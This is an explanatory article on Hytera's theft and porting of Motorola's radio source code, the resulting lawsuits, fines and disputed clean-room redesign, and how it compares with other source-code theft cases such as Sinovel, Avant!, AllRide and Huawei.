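G.S. Kok suggested copying this arrangement in March 2008, and Hytera announced it to the engineers affected at the beginning of July. Chia's presentation put the cost of Hytera's radio at about 900 renminbi, against a target of 478. Removing the FPGA would save only 38.5 renminbi, about 9 per cent of the reduction Hytera wanted, but it would also free space on the circuit board and use less battery power. Chia also listed faults in the FPGA's existing code. Hytera's radio would lose contact at about 5 kilometres, while Motorola's reached 6, and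 listeners might not hear a user who spoke softly.

At the trial Hytera argued instead that the engineers from Motorola didn't know how to work with the FPGA, got rid of it to hide this, and then used Motorola's code without permission to make up for lost time. On this account, Sun's radio would have reached the market sooner, and the theft delayed Hytera. Perram rejected this, partly because the engineers never mentioned such a motive in emails among themselves. Their stated reasons for dropping the FPGA also turned out to be correct. Chia did complain that few FPGA specialists were left in Shenzhen, but Hytera could have recalled those who had gone to Harbin with Sun.

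Removing the FPGA made Motorola's code easier to use, whether or not anyone intended it. Engineers program an FPGA by describing circuits, so they can't simply load a routine written in C++ for an ordinary processor. Hytera now needed software for a DSP called the C55, and Motorola had already written software for the same job. The main chips were also related. Chia's cost comparison listed an OMAP 1710 for Motorola and an OMAP 5912 for Hytera. Guotong had copied AMSC's converter closely enough to run AMSC's software. Hytera didn't go nearly that far, but it did move its design closer to the hardware that Motorola's code suited.

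### Fitting the code to Hytera's radio

G.S. Kok asked for an estimate of the work in man-months, including the effort to "re-write softwares to look different from Motorola". Chia sent him a list on 25 June 2008. In the selection below, "reuse" is Chia's word, and Perram understood it here to mean the reuse of Motorola's code. (Perram later gives a shorter list of the routines that Hytera planned to copy, so some of these entries are uncertain.)

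| Work needed for the C55 | Starting point | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| Sending digital signals | Hytera's FPGA code | 0.5 |
| Receiving digital signals | Hytera's FPGA code, plus a missing filter | 2 to 4 |
| Timer, signal detector and links to the radio circuits | New code, partly based on Motorola's | 6 |
| Microphone volume control | Reuse | 2 |
| Noise suppressor | Reuse | 2 |
| Microphone equaliser | New code | 1 |
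| Decoding analogue signalling | Hytera's finished code, in need of testing | 5 |

Chia allowed two months for a noise suppressor that Hytera would copy and one month for an equaliser that it would write itself. The equaliser may have been a simpler program, but the estimates still show that a lot of work remained after the copying. Hytera had to adapt each routine and test how well it performed, and testing could take five months even for code that was already finished.

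The full list came to 37.5 months of work, in two parts of 14 and 23.5 months. Perram observed that 23.5 months was close to the time Hytera took. The match is probably a coincidence, because several engineers shared the work and the list covered only the consequences of removing the FPGA. The team also had to lay out a new circuit board, reduce the number of parts and improve the radio circuits. Motorola's code could not do any of that, although Motorola's documents and former employees could help.

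The timer is a good example of porting. A digital radio needs one to keep its bursts within their 30-millisecond turns, and the new design needed one that ran on the C55. Y.T. Kok suggested a scaled-down version of Motorola's. The engineers could not use Motorola's timer unchanged, because it had to control Hytera's transmitter and receiver. Hytera also had trouble detecting the start of an incoming burst, because its existing method failed when the signal was weak. A task list from August 2008 proposed looking into reuse and explained that Motorola's radios first found the approximate position of the burst and then refined it. A competent programmer could have written something similar from that explanation alone.

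Hytera used only some of the Motorola code it had. Perram found that the team wrote a lot of its own software and kept some of Sun's, and he described its use of Motorola's code as "discerning but significant". His impression was that the engineers cared most about speed, so they copied code when that was the quickest way to get something working, and otherwise adapted Hytera's code or wrote their own.

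Hamilton writes that Hytera inserted segments of the stolen code into its products, along with some of Motorola's minor coding errors. Perram found that 61 lines in a file called rs_xlt_utilities.c matched part of Motorola's Xlate program closely enough to infringe. Huang sent a colleague files that still had their Motorola names, such as framer.h and hal_omap_rftimer.cpp.

In other places someone had changed the labels. One piece of source code had a Hytera copyright notice for the years 1988 to 2008, although Hytera did not exist in 1988. Presumably somebody had replaced Motorola's name and left the dates alone. The same code had a comment containing the word "Moto". The engineers also put Hytera's logo on a Motorola guide to testing radio hardware but left the names of Motorola's engineers inside.

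Chia also recorded a discussion with Y.T. Kok about how to bring over a whole Motorola software library. They considered reusing all of it, converting it into another programming language, or extracting only the components they needed and changing how these connected to other programs. They chose to extract components because it took the least effort and Motorola would be less likely to notice the copying if it disassembled the result. A later note contained a proposal to use code wrappers, thin layers of new code that pass requests from one program to another, and to give other engineers only a compiled library and the short file needed to use it.

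This secrecy probably slowed the work, though nobody knows by how much. Chia's colleagues couldn't easily repair a compiled library themselves, so he asked them to report problems to him. Rangan said that emailing libraries between engineers was a highly irregular way to develop software, and Perram agreed that it would normally lead to chaos. He concluded that Hytera's team, whose leaders had learned their trade at Motorola, did it to leave less evidence.

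In February 2009, another department at Hytera asked for some of the software. An engineer named Yu Yang replied that most of the code was still being developed or debugged, or had not been started. The team planned to finish everything by July. If the team could share the code now, he wrote, it could ship the radios now, and "of course we can only dream so". Hytera launched the radios about eight months after the July target.

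Porting delayed Hytera, but it's impossible to say how much of the 21 months it accounts for, because Hytera was designing the hardware at the same time and converting its own FPGA code as well as Motorola's. If it had already owned a finished radio with a suitable processor, it could perhaps have launched within a year. It still couldn't have matched Sinovel's 87 days, because it needed most of a radio's software, while Sinovel only wanted to upgrade a machine that already worked.

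### How much time and money the theft saved

Perram found that the former Motorola engineers brought Hytera to market at least 15 months early and gave it a product that could compete with Motorola's.

The 15 months follow from Perram's finding that Sun's prototype would not have been ready for commercial development before the end of 2009. Sun had allowed about 18 months between the prototype of September 2007 and a launch. Adding 18 months to the end of 2009 gives the middle of 2011, about 15 months after the real launch in March 2010. Fifteen months is a minimum, because Perram thought the prototype might well have needed more than two years of further work.

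Perram thought Hytera would never have finished Sun's radio, and called the question of how long it would have taken "somewhat arid". Hytera would more likely have started again. It could have hired the same engineers, told them to bring nothing with them, and let them design a cheaper radio with two processors. If that had taken as long as Motorola's project, the radio would have launched in early 2012, and the theft would have saved nearly two years. But Motorola started before a standard was published, and Hytera already had some usable code, so an honest second attempt could have been quicker.

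I think the estimate that G.S. Kok passed on by email in February 2008 is only weak evidence that Motorola's code saved Hytera little time. The team told him it needed 24 months to reach production, and Hytera launched almost exactly 24 months later. If the estimate assumed only honest work, the code may have saved very little time. But the same email asked for Motorola's experts, so Kok was already planning on their help. Hytera's later targets for the launch also proved too optimistic by eight or nine months, and an honest project would presumably have slipped as well. Perram also accepted Rangan's evidence that Hytera developed its firmware far faster than one would usually expect.

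Fifteen months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time saved by everything the engineers did, including their legitimate work. The code alone probably saved less, because their advice to remove the FPGA and their answers to Zhang's questions also saved time, and some of that help drew on general skill that any employer may hire. The quality of the radios also came from all of the engineers' work, not only the code. Witnesses at the American trial described Hytera's radios as functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's, which was a much better result than finishing Sun's expensive radio sooner.

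The American trial court found that the theft had saved Hytera $73.6 million in research and development, though the court left this sum out of the final damages because it overlapped with the profits that Hytera also had to give up. The sum probably reflects what it would have cost to develop the stolen technology from the beginning, including work that other engineers could have done at the same time without delaying the launch. A team of 60 working for 15 months does 75 person-years of work, so if the sum covered only that team, it would come to nearly $1 million a year for each person. Hytera can't have been spending close to that much, even with equipment and test sites included.

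## How Hytera's copying was proved, penalised and redesigned

Hytera sold radios containing Motorola's code for almost ten years before an American jury found it liable. Hytera then spent 18 months on a redesign, but in 2025 a judge ruled that the new radios were substantially the same product. Thieves rarely have to remove stolen code and defend the result in court, so the redesign is unusually good evidence of how much Hytera still depended on the code it stole.

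### Proving copying when code is missing

Hytera deliberately deleted source code to suppress evidence that might help a copyright suit, according to the Federal Court of Australia. Motorola had to make its case from the surviving source files, some compiled files, and the emails and documents left by Hytera's engineers.

Motorola's and Hytera's programs would have resembled each other even if nobody had copied anything, because both companies' radios follow the same European standard. Any engineer who writes the timer, for example, has to allow for turns of 30 milliseconds. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, because no standard requires them. Hamilton writes that minor errors in Motorola's code appeared in exactly the same spots in Hytera's. When two programs contain the same errors in the same places, somebody has almost certainly copied. But a few shared errors can't establish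 whether they copied one routine or the whole program.

Comparing source files line by line gives a better idea of how much was copied. Perram's finding about the 61 lines that matched Motorola's Xlate program came from surviving source code. But the method needs source code from both sides, and it undercounts the copying if the thief has reworded the code, as G.S. Kok's team planned to do.

For some of Hytera's software, Motorola's evidence was little more than the file and function names in compiled libraries. An unusual name can still be a useful clue. If one company's heater software had a routine called correct_for_limescale_v2 and a rival's had a routine with the same name, the rival's programmers had probably seen the original. That wouldn't prove they had copied the routine, because a programmer may write new code under an old name so that other programs can still call it. A thief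 can also change the names, so a lack of matching names doesn't rule out copying.

The Australian court also considered the old legal maxim that all things are presumed against the wrongdoer. It allows a judge to infer that a file would have hurt the party who destroyed it. This inference stops a thief from benefiting by deleting evidence, but it doesn't reveal what was in the file.

Motorola sued in Australia over 11 computer programs, and Perram found in 2022 that Hytera had infringed the copyright in six. Hytera infringed only if it had copied a "substantial part" of a program. Motorola argued on appeal that Perram had considered small segments separately and looked only at what each one did, not at how original it was. A thief who copied 50 short routines might escape under such a test, because no single routine would be substantial. In December 2024 the appeal court upheld Motorola's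 copyright grounds, rejected Hytera's, and held that Perram's approach was wrong. Perram had not made the findings of fact needed to decide how many of the 11 programs Hytera had infringed under the correct approach, so the court ordered a further hearing, and the count of six is not final.

The two sides disagreed even more in the American case. Hytera told the jury that Motorola's secrets had contaminated only 4 per cent of its code. Stephen Wicker, an expert witness for Motorola, said Hytera's engineers had written all 3,500 of their source files with Motorola's code available to them, so he could not call any of them independent. Both claims could be roughly true, because Hytera counted copied text and Wicker counted everything the stolen material might have influenced. Perram's finding that Hytera copied selectively suggests the copied text was a minority of the code. The jury accepted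 Motorola's case in full after about two hours of deliberation.

### Ten years from launch to verdict

| Event | Date | Time since the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hytera launches its radios | March 2010 | 0 |
| Motorola sues in the United States | March 2017 | 7 years |
| Motorola adds copyright claims | August 2018 | 8 years 5 months |
| Jury finds Hytera liable | February 2020 | 9 years 11 months |
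| Hytera launches the redesigned H-Series | October 2021 | 11 years 7 months |
| Hytera first pays royalties, into escrow | September 2023 | 13 years 6 months |
| Judge rules that Hytera owes royalties on the H-Series | August 2025 | 15 years 5 months |

Motorola first sued over patents and trade secrets. It added the copyright claims only after Hytera had to disclose its source code for the patent litigation. Hytera's radios were on public sale, but they contained only object code. AMSC had caught Sinovel much sooner because its technicians could still inspect the turbines.

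The need for source code explains the 17 months between the lawsuit and the copyright claims, but not the seven years before the lawsuit. Motorola may have waited partly because the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law behind most of the damages, took effect only in May 2016. But Motorola also sued under an older Illinois law, so it probably didn't have to wait. By the time of the trial, Hytera had earned $734.1 million in revenue from the radios in dispute.

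### The redesign

Hytera first tried to rewrite the disputed code before the American trial. It began in June 2019, after Motorola had set out its copyright claims in Australia, and started putting the new firmware in its radios on 22 November. In those five months Hytera evidently managed to rewrite the routines that Motorola had identified, but it probably did not remove everything else that came from Motorola, since an American judge, Charles Norgle, found in January 2021 that Hytera still had no comparable radio designed without Motorola's secrets.

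The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois describes the larger redesign in *Motorola Solutions, Inc., et al. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2025). It began in the spring of 2020, shortly after the verdict. Andy Grimmett, who had been Hytera's expert witness, and Cameron McDonald, a consultant, led the work from outside Hytera's engineering staff, with 100 Hytera engineers under them. The resulting H-Series went on sale in Europe in October 2021 and in the United States two months later. Hytera's representatives in the United States said they had redesigned it "from the ground up" in "a clean room".

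A clean room is a way to write a competing program without copying. For example, one engineer reads a rival's water heater program and writes down that it keeps the water between 55 and 60 degrees. A second engineer, who has never seen the program, writes a new one from that description. Her program may be similar to the rival's, but she can't have copied it.

Hytera began its redesign with Gen 2, an unreleased program of 1.3 million lines that it had developed for a newer signal processor called the C67. Gen 2 shared an ancestor with the software in the PDC760, one of the radios at issue in the trial, and Grimmett admitted that Gen 2 was "not clean". He thought Professor Sun's prototype was too old to be a good starting point. He said starting from scratch would have meant throwing away a lot of software that Motorola had never accused Hytera of copying.

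Grimmett and McDonald went through Gen 2 one module at a time and recommended that Hytera delete any module they thought used Motorola's secrets. If the radio needed one of these modules, they looked for an off-the-shelf replacement, and if there was none, they asked the clean-room team to write one. Hytera said this removed more than 500,000 lines and added more than 300,000. On those figures, nearly 800,000 of Gen 2's lines remained, about 70 per cent of the finished program. Some of the deleted lines were only the revision history, a record of past changes that doesn't affect how the radio works.

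| Part of the radio | What happened to it in the H-Series |
|---|---|
| Two middleware modules, which pass requests between other programs | Hytera replaced them with one new module from the clean room |
| Voice-activated transmission (VOX) | Hytera launched without it, then added a clean-room version |
| Connectivity layer | Hytera said it removed the layer and never replaced it |
| XCMP, a control protocol that Hytera had originally copied whole and renamed HRCP | Hytera said it replaced the code; Wicker found the same functions in simpler data structures |
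| Timer | Wicker found that Hytera had mostly substituted new names for old ones |
| Protocol stack, the layers of software that handle a message | Hytera removed references to other modules but kept the layers |
| Testing procedures | A document for the H-Series still had parameters similar to those in a disputed test plan |

Wicker called one of these changes "flattening". Suppose the heater's program keeps its upper limit in a group called "temperatures", inside a larger group called "settings". An engineer could flatten this into a single list with an entry called "maximum temperature". The two files would differ in many places, but the heater would still switch off at 60.

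An early planning spreadsheet listed at least eight of Motorola's trade secrets, including the signal-processing code and the overall architecture, for which Hytera planned no separate rewrite. The spreadsheet's author wrote that Motorola had made no "bona fide accusations" about them beyond other modules already discussed. Hytera replied that the spreadsheet came from the first week of the project and did not reflect what its engineers later did. That is a fair objection to treating it as a list of the final changes, but there was other evidence that the architecture had survived.

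### Why the judge rejected the clean-room defence

Hytera argued that Motorola's secrets were particular ways of implementing ideas, not the ideas themselves. Motorola's own witnesses had described them this way at trial. Any radio maker is free to build software in layers or put common services in middleware, so Hytera believed it only had to replace Motorola's versions of these. It added that someone in any clean-room project has to look at the old code to know what to avoid.

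Judge Martha Pacold, who had taken over the case, accepted the last point for the sake of argument, but she objected mainly to the code Hytera had started with. The jury had found that Hytera took all of Motorola's claimed secrets, including the architecture that determined how the modules fitted together, and Hytera had built Gen 2 on them. An engineer who replaced a module in Gen 2 already knew from the old code that the radio needed such a module and what it had to do. In Pacold's view, Hytera was still benefiting from problems Motorola had solved.

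The clean room also had gaps. Only the team writing new modules worked in isolation, and it took its instructions from people who had worked on the earlier radios. Another team was supposed to delete old code and insert outside replacements, but it also wrote new code to make the replacements fit. Members of several teams could open the original Gen 2 code throughout the project because Hytera had left it on a server. McDonald, who was supposed to supervise the redesign, never visited Hytera while it was under way and admitted that he didn't know what happened internally. Grimmett had told the jury that none of the information Motorola claimed as trade secrets was actually secret. He said he had set that opinion aside for the redesign, but he never explained his new analysis in writing.

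Pacold also found the speed of the work suspicious. Motorola's expert Rangan called 18 months "very aggressive" and would have expected an independent project to take about as long as Motorola's, which took four years. That comparison is less convincing than Pacold's other reasons. Hytera had 100 engineers on the project and ten years' experience selling digital radios, and it was entitled to keep the software it had written itself, so an honest redesign might well have taken less time than Motorola's project.

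Hytera could probably have built a radio without Motorola's code by 2020. None of its witnesses claimed that starting again was technically impossible, and Pacold found that the company had kept Gen 2 for business reasons. If Rangan's estimate was right, starting from Gen 2 saved Hytera about two and a half years, though the true figure was probably lower, so the theft was still saving it time a decade after the launch. Even the partial redesign took 18 months, not much less than the 21 to 24 months Hytera had spent turning the stolen material into its first radio.

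Pacold did not decide whether the H-Series still infringed Motorola's copyright, because its use of Motorola's trade secrets was enough to decide the case. Hytera appealed, and at a hearing the judges "seemed unsure" that she was right to give Motorola a share of the sales, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. If Hytera wins, it may owe nothing for the H-Series under the existing royalty order, but the evidence about how its engineers did the work will not change.

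### What the courts awarded and what Hytera has paid

In February 2020 the jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million. Norgle took out the $73.6 million in avoided research costs, which overlapped with Hytera's profits. The jury had set punitive damages at twice the compensation for trade secrets, so every dollar he removed took two more with it. Apart from rounding, this gives the reduced award, in millions of dollars:

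764.6 − 73.6 − (2 × 73.6) = 543.7

Interest, costs and lawyers' fees brought the judgment to $631.6 million, according to The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera as Landmark Trade Secret Case* (2026).

In 2024 the American appeal court upheld $407.4 million of this for trade secret theft but ordered a new calculation of the $136.3 million for copyright infringement. Motorola kept copies of its code on servers in several countries and had not shown that the engineers downloaded it from the Illinois server. Without a first act of copying in the United States, American copyright law did not cover Hytera's foreign sales. Hamilton expected the copyright damages to fall to perhaps a tenth of the original. In January 2025 Motorola asked for at least $14.6 million, according to Law360's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. et al v. Hytera Communications Corporation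 Ltd. et al*, and the recalculation was still pending in August 2026. Hytera also asked the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd., Petitioner v. Motorola Solutions, Inc., et al* (2025) to review the 2024 decision.

Norgle refused to ban Hytera's older radios, partly because a worldwide ban might cause difficulties during the pandemic. Instead, he ordered Hytera to pay royalties of $80.32 for each radio and $378.16 for each repeater (a base station that relays signals between radios) sold from July 2019 onward. He set the rates to take all the profit Hytera could expect. Hytera paid nothing until Pacold held it in contempt in August 2023. It then put the money it owed into escrow.

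For the H-Series, Pacold ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in unpaid royalties and $11.2 million in interest. She later added $31 million, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of a Motorola financial filing. Hytera's appeal does not automatically suspend its duty to pay.

| Penalty | Amount ordered | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| Damages, interest, costs and fees | $631.6 million, before the copyright reduction | $232 million by 4 July 2026 |
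| Royalties on the older radios | $80.32 per radio and $378.16 per repeater | $61 million, which Motorola received in 2024 |
| Royalties and interest on the H-Series | About $101 million | Motorola was still trying to collect in August 2026, when the debt had grown to about $116 million |
| Criminal fine | $50 million | Due by the end of 2029 |

The $232 million is less than the roughly $272 million in profit that Norgle found Hytera had made from the disputed radios by June 2019. Hytera also had the use of that money for years. *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* (Shao, 2026) gives a higher total of $258 million for January 2026, but that figure includes the royalties on the older radios.

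A sales ban would have hurt Hytera sooner, and one was briefly in force in April 2024. In June 2022, Hytera had secretly asked a Shenzhen court to declare that the H-Series used none of Motorola's secrets, and Motorola found out only in November 2023. Pacold ordered Hytera to withdraw the case. When it failed to comply, she banned it from selling two-way radios worldwide and fined it $1 million a day, according to Motorola Solutions' *Hytera continues to use stolen trade secrets*. The appeal court suspended these sanctions later that month, as Urgent Communications reported in *Hytera back in business, as appeals court halts sanctions*.

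Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal trade secrets. On 5 March 2026 (World Journal, *中國海能達竊密摩托羅拉 芝加哥聯邦法院判罰5000萬*), Judge John Tharp fined it $50 million, compared with Sinovel's $1.5 million, and put it on probation for five years. Tharp found that the theft had cost Motorola $214 million in lost profits, but he ordered no further restitution because Hytera's payments in the civil case already covered the loss (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology*, 2026). Motorola had asked for $290.3 million. G.S. Kok had pleaded guilty in 2022 and was still awaiting sentencing, and there were warrants for six other Hytera employees.

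In August 2026, Motorola asked for permission to add claims about Hytera's latest radio to the source-code case, and Hytera objected to the "rush", according to *Motorola Rival Blasts 'Rush' To Add Latest Radio To IP Fight* (Wood, 2026).

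## Other thefts of commercial code, including those that led to no product

Sinovel was running stolen code in working turbines within 87 days, while Hytera took about two years to launch a radio. This section compares them with other companies and programmers accused of taking commercial source code, to see whether either is typical. The comparison is rough because courts seldom had to establish when a thief first got the code to work.

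### Start-ups founded or joined by the victim's engineers

Cadence Design Systems sold software for designing computer chips. Part of that design work is routing, or choosing paths for the huge number of wires that connect a chip's components. In 1991 four Cadence employees left to found a competitor, later called Avant!, according to a case study from the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Gerald Hsu, a senior Cadence executive, became Avant!'s chief executive in 1994, and several of Cadence's most important programmers followed him.

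In 1995 a Cadence engineer found a bug in Avant!'s software that resembled one he had accidentally created several years earlier, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Cadence Design Sys. v. Avant! Corp., 29 Cal. 4th 215 (2002)* (2002). Cadence sued that December. According to the Dutch magazine Computable, Cadence supported its complaint with a statement from someone who did business with both companies and had found more than 4,000 identical strings of characters in a Cadence program and ArcCell XO, an unreleased Avant! product. That is far too many to explain by the programmers having trained at the same company, though shared training might well account for some.

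Judges later banned sales of Avant!'s ArcCell, and the dispute moved to its successors, Aquarius and Apollo (Los Angeles Times' *Cadence Wins Injunction Against Avant*). By 2001 courts had found literal copying in both ArcCell and Aquarius. Design & Reuse's *Cadence to seek huge damages, Apollo injunction* reports that Cadence's representative, McKeithen, believed Avant! had probably removed the copied lines by then but was still using Cadence's secret methods. Avant! replied that the algorithms Cadence called secret were publicly available. Hytera's redesign led to much the same argument about what remains of stolen code after a company rewrites it.

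Avant! and six employees pleaded no contest to criminal charges, accepting punishment without admitting guilt. Avant! paid $195 million in restitution and $265 million to settle the civil case, according to Cadence's lawyers, Keker & Van Nest.

Avant! took at most about four years to use Cadence's code in its own product, counting from its founding in 1991 to the discovery of the bug, and perhaps much less. The California Supreme Court noted that the two companies had settled an earlier dispute in June 1994, apparently without discussing Avant!'s alleged use of Cadence's source code. The court had to decide how such a settlement affects a claim over stolen secrets, which mattered only if Avant! had first misused the code before June 1994.

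The dates for XTAL, a Californian start-up, are even less useful. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. The light blurs very fine patterns, so ASML also sells software that calculates how to distort a pattern to make it print correctly. Former ASML employees set up XTAL in 2014, and the theft took place in 2015, according to eeNews Europe's *ASML wins punitive damages in Chinese IP theft case*. ASML alleged that XTAL recruited some employees while they still worked at ASML and had them copy ASML's secrets onto hard drives (Winston & Strawn's *California Jury Awards More Than $220 Million in Trade Secret Theft Case* (2018)).

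The Register (2019) reports that the theft helped XTAL win a lucrative contract with one of ASML's largest customers. Nobody seems to have published the date of the contract, but if XTAL won it before ASML sued in 2016, that was very quick for a new company.

A jury found against XTAL on all five of ASML's claims in November 2018, and XTAL filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later. The final judgment was $845 million, mainly because of the research and development costs that XTAL had saved, according to ASML (2019). That is more than ten times the saving the American court found in Hytera's case, but it also includes punitive damages. Neither sum can be converted into months, so any estimate of speed has to leave out XTAL.

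### WeRide and the ten-week demonstration

WeRide develops self-driving cars for the Chinese market. Its board removed the chief executive, Jing Wang, in January 2018. Its director of hardware, Kun Huang, left on 13 August and joined a rival, AllRide. WeRide accused Huang of taking source code that builds detailed maps, works out the car's position from its sensors, and decides how the car should behave in different traffic situations. It said many engineers had spent 18 months developing this code, at a cost of more than $45 million.

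At a recruiting event in Nanjing on 22 October, ten weeks after Huang left WeRide, AllRide showed a video of its car. The car drove with nobody in the driver's seat, stopped for pedestrians and changed lanes to pass a slower vehicle. WeRide's expert witness, Matthew Walter, said AllRide could not have developed these abilities independently in ten weeks, even if Huang had joined a fully equipped research team.

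When Judge Edward Davila granted a preliminary injunction against AllRide and Huang in March 2019, he treated this speed as evidence of theft, writing that implausibly fast development can contribute to a finding of misappropriation. He also considered Huang's senior role and the position of the radar on AllRide's cars, which was in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide's. Walter said WeRide's code for interpreting the radar would only be useful with the radar there. The judge added that AllRide's other engineers should have realised that Huang had brought outside technology with him.

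Six days before he left, Huang himself copied 1,192 files from a shared WeRide laptop to a USB device and completely erased another laptop. WeRide had not found any of the disputed source code on the device, but the judge still thought the company was likely to prove that Huang had taken the code.

AllRide argued that nobody had shown when its project began and that it might have started 19 weeks before the event. It gave no evidence for this, although it must have known the start date. It also pointed out that WeRide had advertised its own driverless test only five or six weeks after its founding. WeRide answered that its early test was much less demanding. AllRide's point was still reasonable, because ten weeks is suspicious only if an honest team would need much longer to do the same thing.

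Evidence that emerged after the injunction made the case harder to interpret. AllRide handed over the code that it said had driven the car in the video. One of its engineers, Yahui Liu, had testified that the car measured the speed of the vehicle ahead and decided to pass if that vehicle was too slow. Walter found that the code could not make such decisions. AllRide then explained that it had adapted Autoware, a free self-driving program, and used waypoints, which are sets of coordinates for the car to follow.

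An expert for AllRide thought the company's code could have performed the lane change with waypoints and a remote control. For example, a waypoint file could be set to move a car into the left lane after 200 metres and back to the right lane after 300. If a colleague drove a slow car along the right lane at the agreed time, the video would appear to show the software overtaking in response to it. AllRide had not kept the waypoint files, so nobody could test the expert's explanation.

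AllRide had also been automatically deleting emails more than 90 days old, and kept doing so for months after the injunction. The lost emails included weekly reports in which its engineers listed the code they had worked on. In *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020), a ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Davila said he was not finding that the code AllRide had produced was a sham. But he thought the destruction of evidence was so sweeping that nobody could resolve the case on its merits, so he imposed terminating sanctions, which decide a case against a party because of its misconduct.

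The two sides settled on 7 May 2020. As part of the agreement, the judge dismissed all the claims and cancelled both of his injunction orders (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Stipulated Dismissal of All Claims and Counterclaims Pursuant to FRCP 41(a)(2)*, 2020).

If AllRide did use WeRide's code, it probably had slightly more than ten weeks. On 24 July, while still working for WeRide, Huang logged in to an AllRide account a few hours after opening WeRide's source code. The event was 90 days later, almost the same as Sinovel's 87 days. But Sinovel's code worked in commercial turbines, while AllRide's car performed in a video of less than three minutes that might have been staged.

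### Cisco's code in Huawei's routers

Routers direct data between computer networks. Cisco had developed EIGRP, a set of rules that routers use to exchange information about which destinations they can reach. In January 2003 Cisco sued the Chinese company Huawei, alleging that it had copied Cisco's source code, user manuals and other material (Cisco (2003)).

Huawei was a large company with its own router operating system, VRP, so Cisco's code could save it only part of the work. Ward (2003), in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Huawei Technologies, Co., Ltd*, describes Huawei's account of how it got the code, in which an outsider gave a Huawei employee a disk of router code in June 1999 without asking for money or saying where it came from. In July, according to the same account, the EIGRP code on the disk reached an engineer who was writing Huawei's version of EIGRP. Cisco disputed this account.

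Huawei agreed to stop selling any version of VRP that contained the disputed EIGRP code, and Ward accepted for the time being that Huawei had used some of Cisco's code to develop that part of VRP. He did not decide how Huawei had obtained the code. In June 2003 he banned Huawei from using it further and ordered that engineers who had worked with it not work on any replacement. He refused Cisco's request for a wider ban because Cisco had not shown that it needed one for the rest of VRP.

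Some of the similarities had innocent explanations. For example, Huawei's routers used an identification number that belonged to Cisco. But these numbers were public, and on the evidence so far, Ward thought Huawei had used Cisco's number only to make the two companies' equipment work together.

The companies suspended the lawsuit that autumn so an independent expert could review Huawei's products, and the case ended without a trial. A Huawei executive later said that the review had found no infringement, and that the disputed code had come from a third party and was already on the internet. Cisco responded by publishing extracts from the expert's June 2004 report, in which the expert concluded that Huawei had copied a routine called strcmp and had used code from two of Cisco's library files.

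Cisco chose the extracts, so they may leave out findings that favoured Huawei. But the comments and even the spacing matched, and the expert wrote that "Huawei misappropriated this code", which is hard to reconcile with the executive's statement.

The strcmp routine checks whether two pieces of text are the same, such as a typed command and one the router recognises. A programmer could write it in minutes, so copying it can't have saved Huawei much time. But the copying is evidence that Huawei had more of Cisco's code than the EIGRP module. The disk may have contained both the routine and the module, since Huawei described it only as holding code related to routers.

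Cisco sued three years and seven months after the disk arrived, so Huawei took at most that long to get the code into a product. It may have taken much less time, but no court had to establish when Huawei first sold a router containing the code.

### Two programmers who had code and no product

Xu Jiaqiang was a developer for IBM in China until May 2014. He had access to the source code of a clustered file system, which lets many computers use the same files as if they shared a single disk. The FBI heard that he was offering the software to others, and undercover agents contacted him, posing as the founders of a data-storage start-up.

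In August 2015 Xu uploaded a working copy to a computer network that the FBI had set up. According to the Justice Department, he met an agent at a hotel near New York that December and said he had built the copy from his former employer's source code. He also said it contained information that could reveal its origin and offered to alter the code to hide this. The FBI arrested him. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a five-year sentence in January 2018.

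Xu had the software running within 15 months of leaving IBM, but he probably could have done it much sooner. The agents did not give him somewhere to install it until August 2015. He already knew the code, and a file system runs on ordinary computers, so he did not have to design any hardware.

Selling it would have been much harder. Companies entrust their most valuable data to a file system and expect the seller to fix it if something goes wrong. Few would probably have bought one from a lone programmer who could not explain where it came from. Xu told the agent that he had used the code to make software for customers. If that was true, he may already have had a small product that never became public.

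Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer at Goldman Sachs, where he worked on a system that bought and sold securities within fractions of a second. On 5 June 2009, his last day, he sent more than 500,000 lines of the system's source code to a server in Germany. He was leaving for Teza Technologies, a Chicago start-up whose founder wanted a working trading system within six months. The FBI arrested him on 3 July, a day after he took some of the code to Chicago for meetings at Teza.

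Aleynikov said he had meant to collect only the open-source software that Goldman had mixed with its own. Even if he had meant to use everything, he had very little time to do so in 28 days. A trading system needs a fast source of market prices, connections to exchanges and methods for choosing trades, all working together. Aleynikov had mostly worked on the software that moved information between these parts. He had taken some of the parts too, but Teza would still have needed its own connections and had to test the system before risking money on it.

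A federal jury convicted him in 2010, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2012. The court held that the federal trade-secrets law did not then cover software like Goldman's system, which the bank had never intended to sell or license. New York prosecutors charged him again under state law, and the state's highest court upheld a conviction in 2018. None of these courts had to decide whether the code would have worked at Teza.

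Neither case is good evidence that stolen code is hard to turn into a product, because the police stopped both men early. Xu's only documented buyers were FBI agents, and Aleynikov had only just started his new job.

### How far speed depended on the engineers

The next table brings these cases together with Sinovel and Hytera. Several of the times are only upper limits.

| Case | Who came with the code | Time from the theft | What had happened by then |
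|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovel | One engineer | 87 days | The code ran in working turbines |
| Hytera | A team of engineers | 21 to 24 months | Radios went on sale |
| Avant! | Its founders and later recruits | At most about 4 years, counted from its founding | A product contained a copied bug |
| XTAL | Six former employees | No usable date | It had won a large customer |
| AllRide | One senior engineer, if he took the code | 70 to 90 days | It showed a video; nobody verified the code behind it |
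| Huawei | Nobody, by its own account | At most 43 months | Routers containing the code were on sale |
| Xu | Xu himself | At most 15 months after he left IBM | A working copy ran on the FBI's network |
| Aleynikov | Aleynikov himself | 28 days | The FBI arrested him |

Almost every thief in the table had help from someone who had worked for the victim, partly because the code is often easiest to get from a departing engineer. That help makes it nearly impossible to separate the value of the code from the value of the person who brought it. For example, the programmers who left Cadence knew how to write chip-design software and might have built a good competing product without copying anything.

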